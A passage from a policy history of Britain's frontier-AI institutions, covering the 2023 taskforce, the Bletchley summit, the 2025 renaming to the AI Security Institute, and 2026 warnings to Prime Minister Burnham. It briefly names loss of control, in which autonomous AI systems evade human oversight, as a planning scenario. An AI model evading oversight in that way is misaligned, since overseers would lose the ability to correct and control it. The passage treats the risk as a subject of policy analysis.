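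When these warnings came, the government had already decided to set up a taskforce but had not yet appointed its chair. In April, Hogarth had published a long newspaper essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". The government would probably not have chosen him as chair two months later if it had still cared mainly about catching up with OpenAI.

The influence of advisers in No 10 is harder to measure. Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser and entrepreneur, began advising Sunak on AI that summer, and Clifford helped to organise the summit. Both clearly affected how quickly the government moved. There is little public evidence of what either told Sunak before he announced the summit on 7 June, so we would be guessing if we said they changed his mind.

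Google DeepMind, which had its headquarters in London, promised the taskforce deep access to its models, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Without this promise the taskforce could have done much less, because a government team cannot test a model that its owner refuses to share. OpenAI and Anthropic were American and could have made the same offer to Washington first.

Sunak also wanted a role for Britain. In a speech that June, he said he hoped to make the country the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The United States had most of the leading laboratories and the European Union was already writing an AI law, but nobody had yet brought governments together to discuss extreme risks. Hosting a summit suits a medium-sized country because it costs little and the host does not need to lead in the technology.

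The strategies may have helped with this ambition. The 2021 review had strongly emphasised shaping the rules for new technology, and in the Refresh the government promised to "engage creatively" where international arrangements had gaps. Diplomats who had spent two years on that aim had some practice when Sunak asked for a summit, but they still needed a prime minister who thought safety was the right subject.

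### Had there been no strategies

Britain would very probably have taken up frontier AI safety even if the government had published nothing about AI in 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT would still have come out, the same researchers would have warned about it, and the same executives would have visited Downing Street. The United States and the European Union, which had different security documents, both adopted measures on the most capable models soon afterwards.

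Without the earlier strategies, the government might have set up the taskforce more slowly or in a less useful form. The taskforce would have needed a different department to house it, possibly one whose minister had no permanent seat among those who decide security policy. It might also have begun as an advisory committee instead of a technical team. These effects are modest, and the Vaccine Taskforce shows that a government can create a capable body quickly without a prior strategy.

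The 2021 commitments on long-term AI safety had produced no visible team by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It is difficult to see why 2023 would have been different without that outside shock. The strategies were neither necessary for the change nor enough to bring it about, though they probably made the new body a little easier to set up.

The claim that the strategies drew attention away from risk is more accurate for March 2023 than for the rest of the year. The Refresh shows officials responding to the most important AI product in years by asking how Britain could have its own. But this focus on capability was too brief to do great damage, because within three months the same body was hiring people to study danger. If framing AI as a competition did serious harm, it was probably in 2022, when the government could have started building that team but did not.

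Another possibility is that ministers found £100 million so readily because they thought they were buying national capability. If so, framing AI as a competition helped secure money for the safety work that later replaced that framing. The public record does not settle this, because ministers had already added the word "safe" by the time they announced the money.

By the end of October 2023 the UK Government reported that the taskforce had tripled its research capacity, to a combined 150 years of experience with frontier AI, and had 11 partner organisations. The taskforce had also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol with Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for British researchers. Capability, the original interest, was therefore still part of the taskforce's work, but no longer its main purpose.

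### What Bletchley covered and what it left out

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI. According to the UK Government, Hogarth's taskforce opened the summit with demonstrations to ground the discussion in evidence. The taskforce then became the core of the AI Safety Institute.

The invitation to China broke clearly with earlier policy. The Refresh, published eight months before the summit, called China an "epoch-defining" challenge. It listed climate and global health as subjects for cooperation with China but, like the 2021 review, did not list AI. At Bletchley, ministers treated loss of control over AI as they had treated pandemics, as a threat to everyone, wherever it started.

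The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave a security reason for having such a body, arguing that only governments could run evaluations that require "access to very sensitive knowledge". To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, for instance, a tester has to know which steps matter and which common mistakes ruin the product. A government can share that knowledge with a few cleared scientists but would not want to give it to every company that trains a model. The institute was also meant to ensure that the country was "not caught off guard" by progress, much as the horizon-scanning function promised in 2021 should have done.

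The summit's two main subjects were misuse and loss of control. It left out military AI, and therefore most of the accidents and instability between states that had worried the Ministry of Defence in 2022. There were probably several reasons for this. Governments already discussed military AI at separate meetings in Geneva and had held a summit on it in The Hague in February 2023. The companies at Bletchley could promise to have their models tested, but could not make commitments about military weapons. Chinese and American officials would also have found it much harder to talk openly if their own weapons had been on the agenda.

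The British government had its own reason to keep autonomous weapons out of the Bletchley summit. Three months later, it told the House of Lords that a treaty on such weapons would threaten its defence interests. Leaving them out also spared it an argument with some of its guests. Military AI was still under discussion elsewhere, and on the summit's first day the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, was in London announcing new supporters for a separate declaration on it.

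Dividing the work this way causes a problem when one model serves both purposes. The institute might test a new model for its ability to break into computer networks and report that criminals could misuse it. If the armed forces then wanted to use the same model to plan cyber operations, the Ministry of Defence would decide under its own rulebook whether it was safe for that use, even though the institute would know the model best. The Bletchley Declaration does not require the two organisations to share what they know.

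### A new name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at a security conference in Munich, days after an AI summit in Paris. At the summit the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked heavy regulation, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the final statement. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

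The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, whose early work included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). This was not quite accurate, because in 2023 the taskforce had brought in an outside group to help develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. Critics quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* saw a pivot from safety to national security.

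Fortune (2025) went further and reported that the institute no longer appeared to be concerned with AI "running amok". The press release partly supported this, as its examples were all of people misusing AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child abuse. Ten days later, though, Kyle (2025) corrected the impression in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore them. In an October answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a minister again included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's remit.

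Kyle's letter also said the institute worked closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on what advanced AI can do in sciences with both civil and military uses. This gave the institute a working link with the Ministry of Defence, which the taskforce's advisory board had lacked. But the work concerned what models might enable other people to do, and the letter gave the institute no role in checking the military's own AI.

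The staff changed gradually. By early 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and also advised the prime minister on AI. By November the directors were Nate Burnikell and de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser. Beaumont's GCHQ background seemed to fit the institute's new name, but people from the 2023 effort still held senior posts.

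### The institute in 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that most of it would join the business department. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) described the changes as scattering technology policy across government. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to another one (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026). The institute that DSIT had housed continued after the department closed, but the department itself, which the 2021 emphasis on science had helped to create, lasted less than three and a half years.

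By then the institute's work was closer to everyday emergency planning. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) said that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond if AI agents cause a serious incident. Ministers were also considering how a cyber security bill could protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control, an event for which emergency planners had no entry in 2021. The ministers described it as a case in which "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

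On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, but wrote that on the current course capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also told Burnham that existing safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

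Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He credited Sunak with founding the institute and said that people must stay in control of the technology, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Budget had also provided another £500 million, to be shared between testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

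In 2021 officials used "security" mostly to mean Britain's position against its rivals, whereas in 2026 the institute's leaders used it for a danger that could start in a friendly company's laboratory. Kyle had asked the institute to test models "wherever they come from", so an American model could be as much of a concern as a Chinese one. By 2025 the older outlook continued in a separate Sovereign AI unit, whose name recalls the taskforce's original job. Kyle announced the unit's partnership with Anthropic on the day he renamed the institute.

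The institute still lacked legal power. In July 2025, when an MP asked whether it would get any, the minister replied that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament. The government had taken the same position, with the same weakness, in July 2022. The legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

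Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judged the institute highly effective but noted that it relies on the leading laboratories' goodwill for access to their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published a day later, listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in Britain's protection. Other gaps were that Britain had no controls on AI that companies use internally and no power to stop dangerous work. On 30 November Burnham asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with testing. If a company refused to show the institute a model it used only in its own laboratory, the institute could warn ministers but could not demand to see the model.
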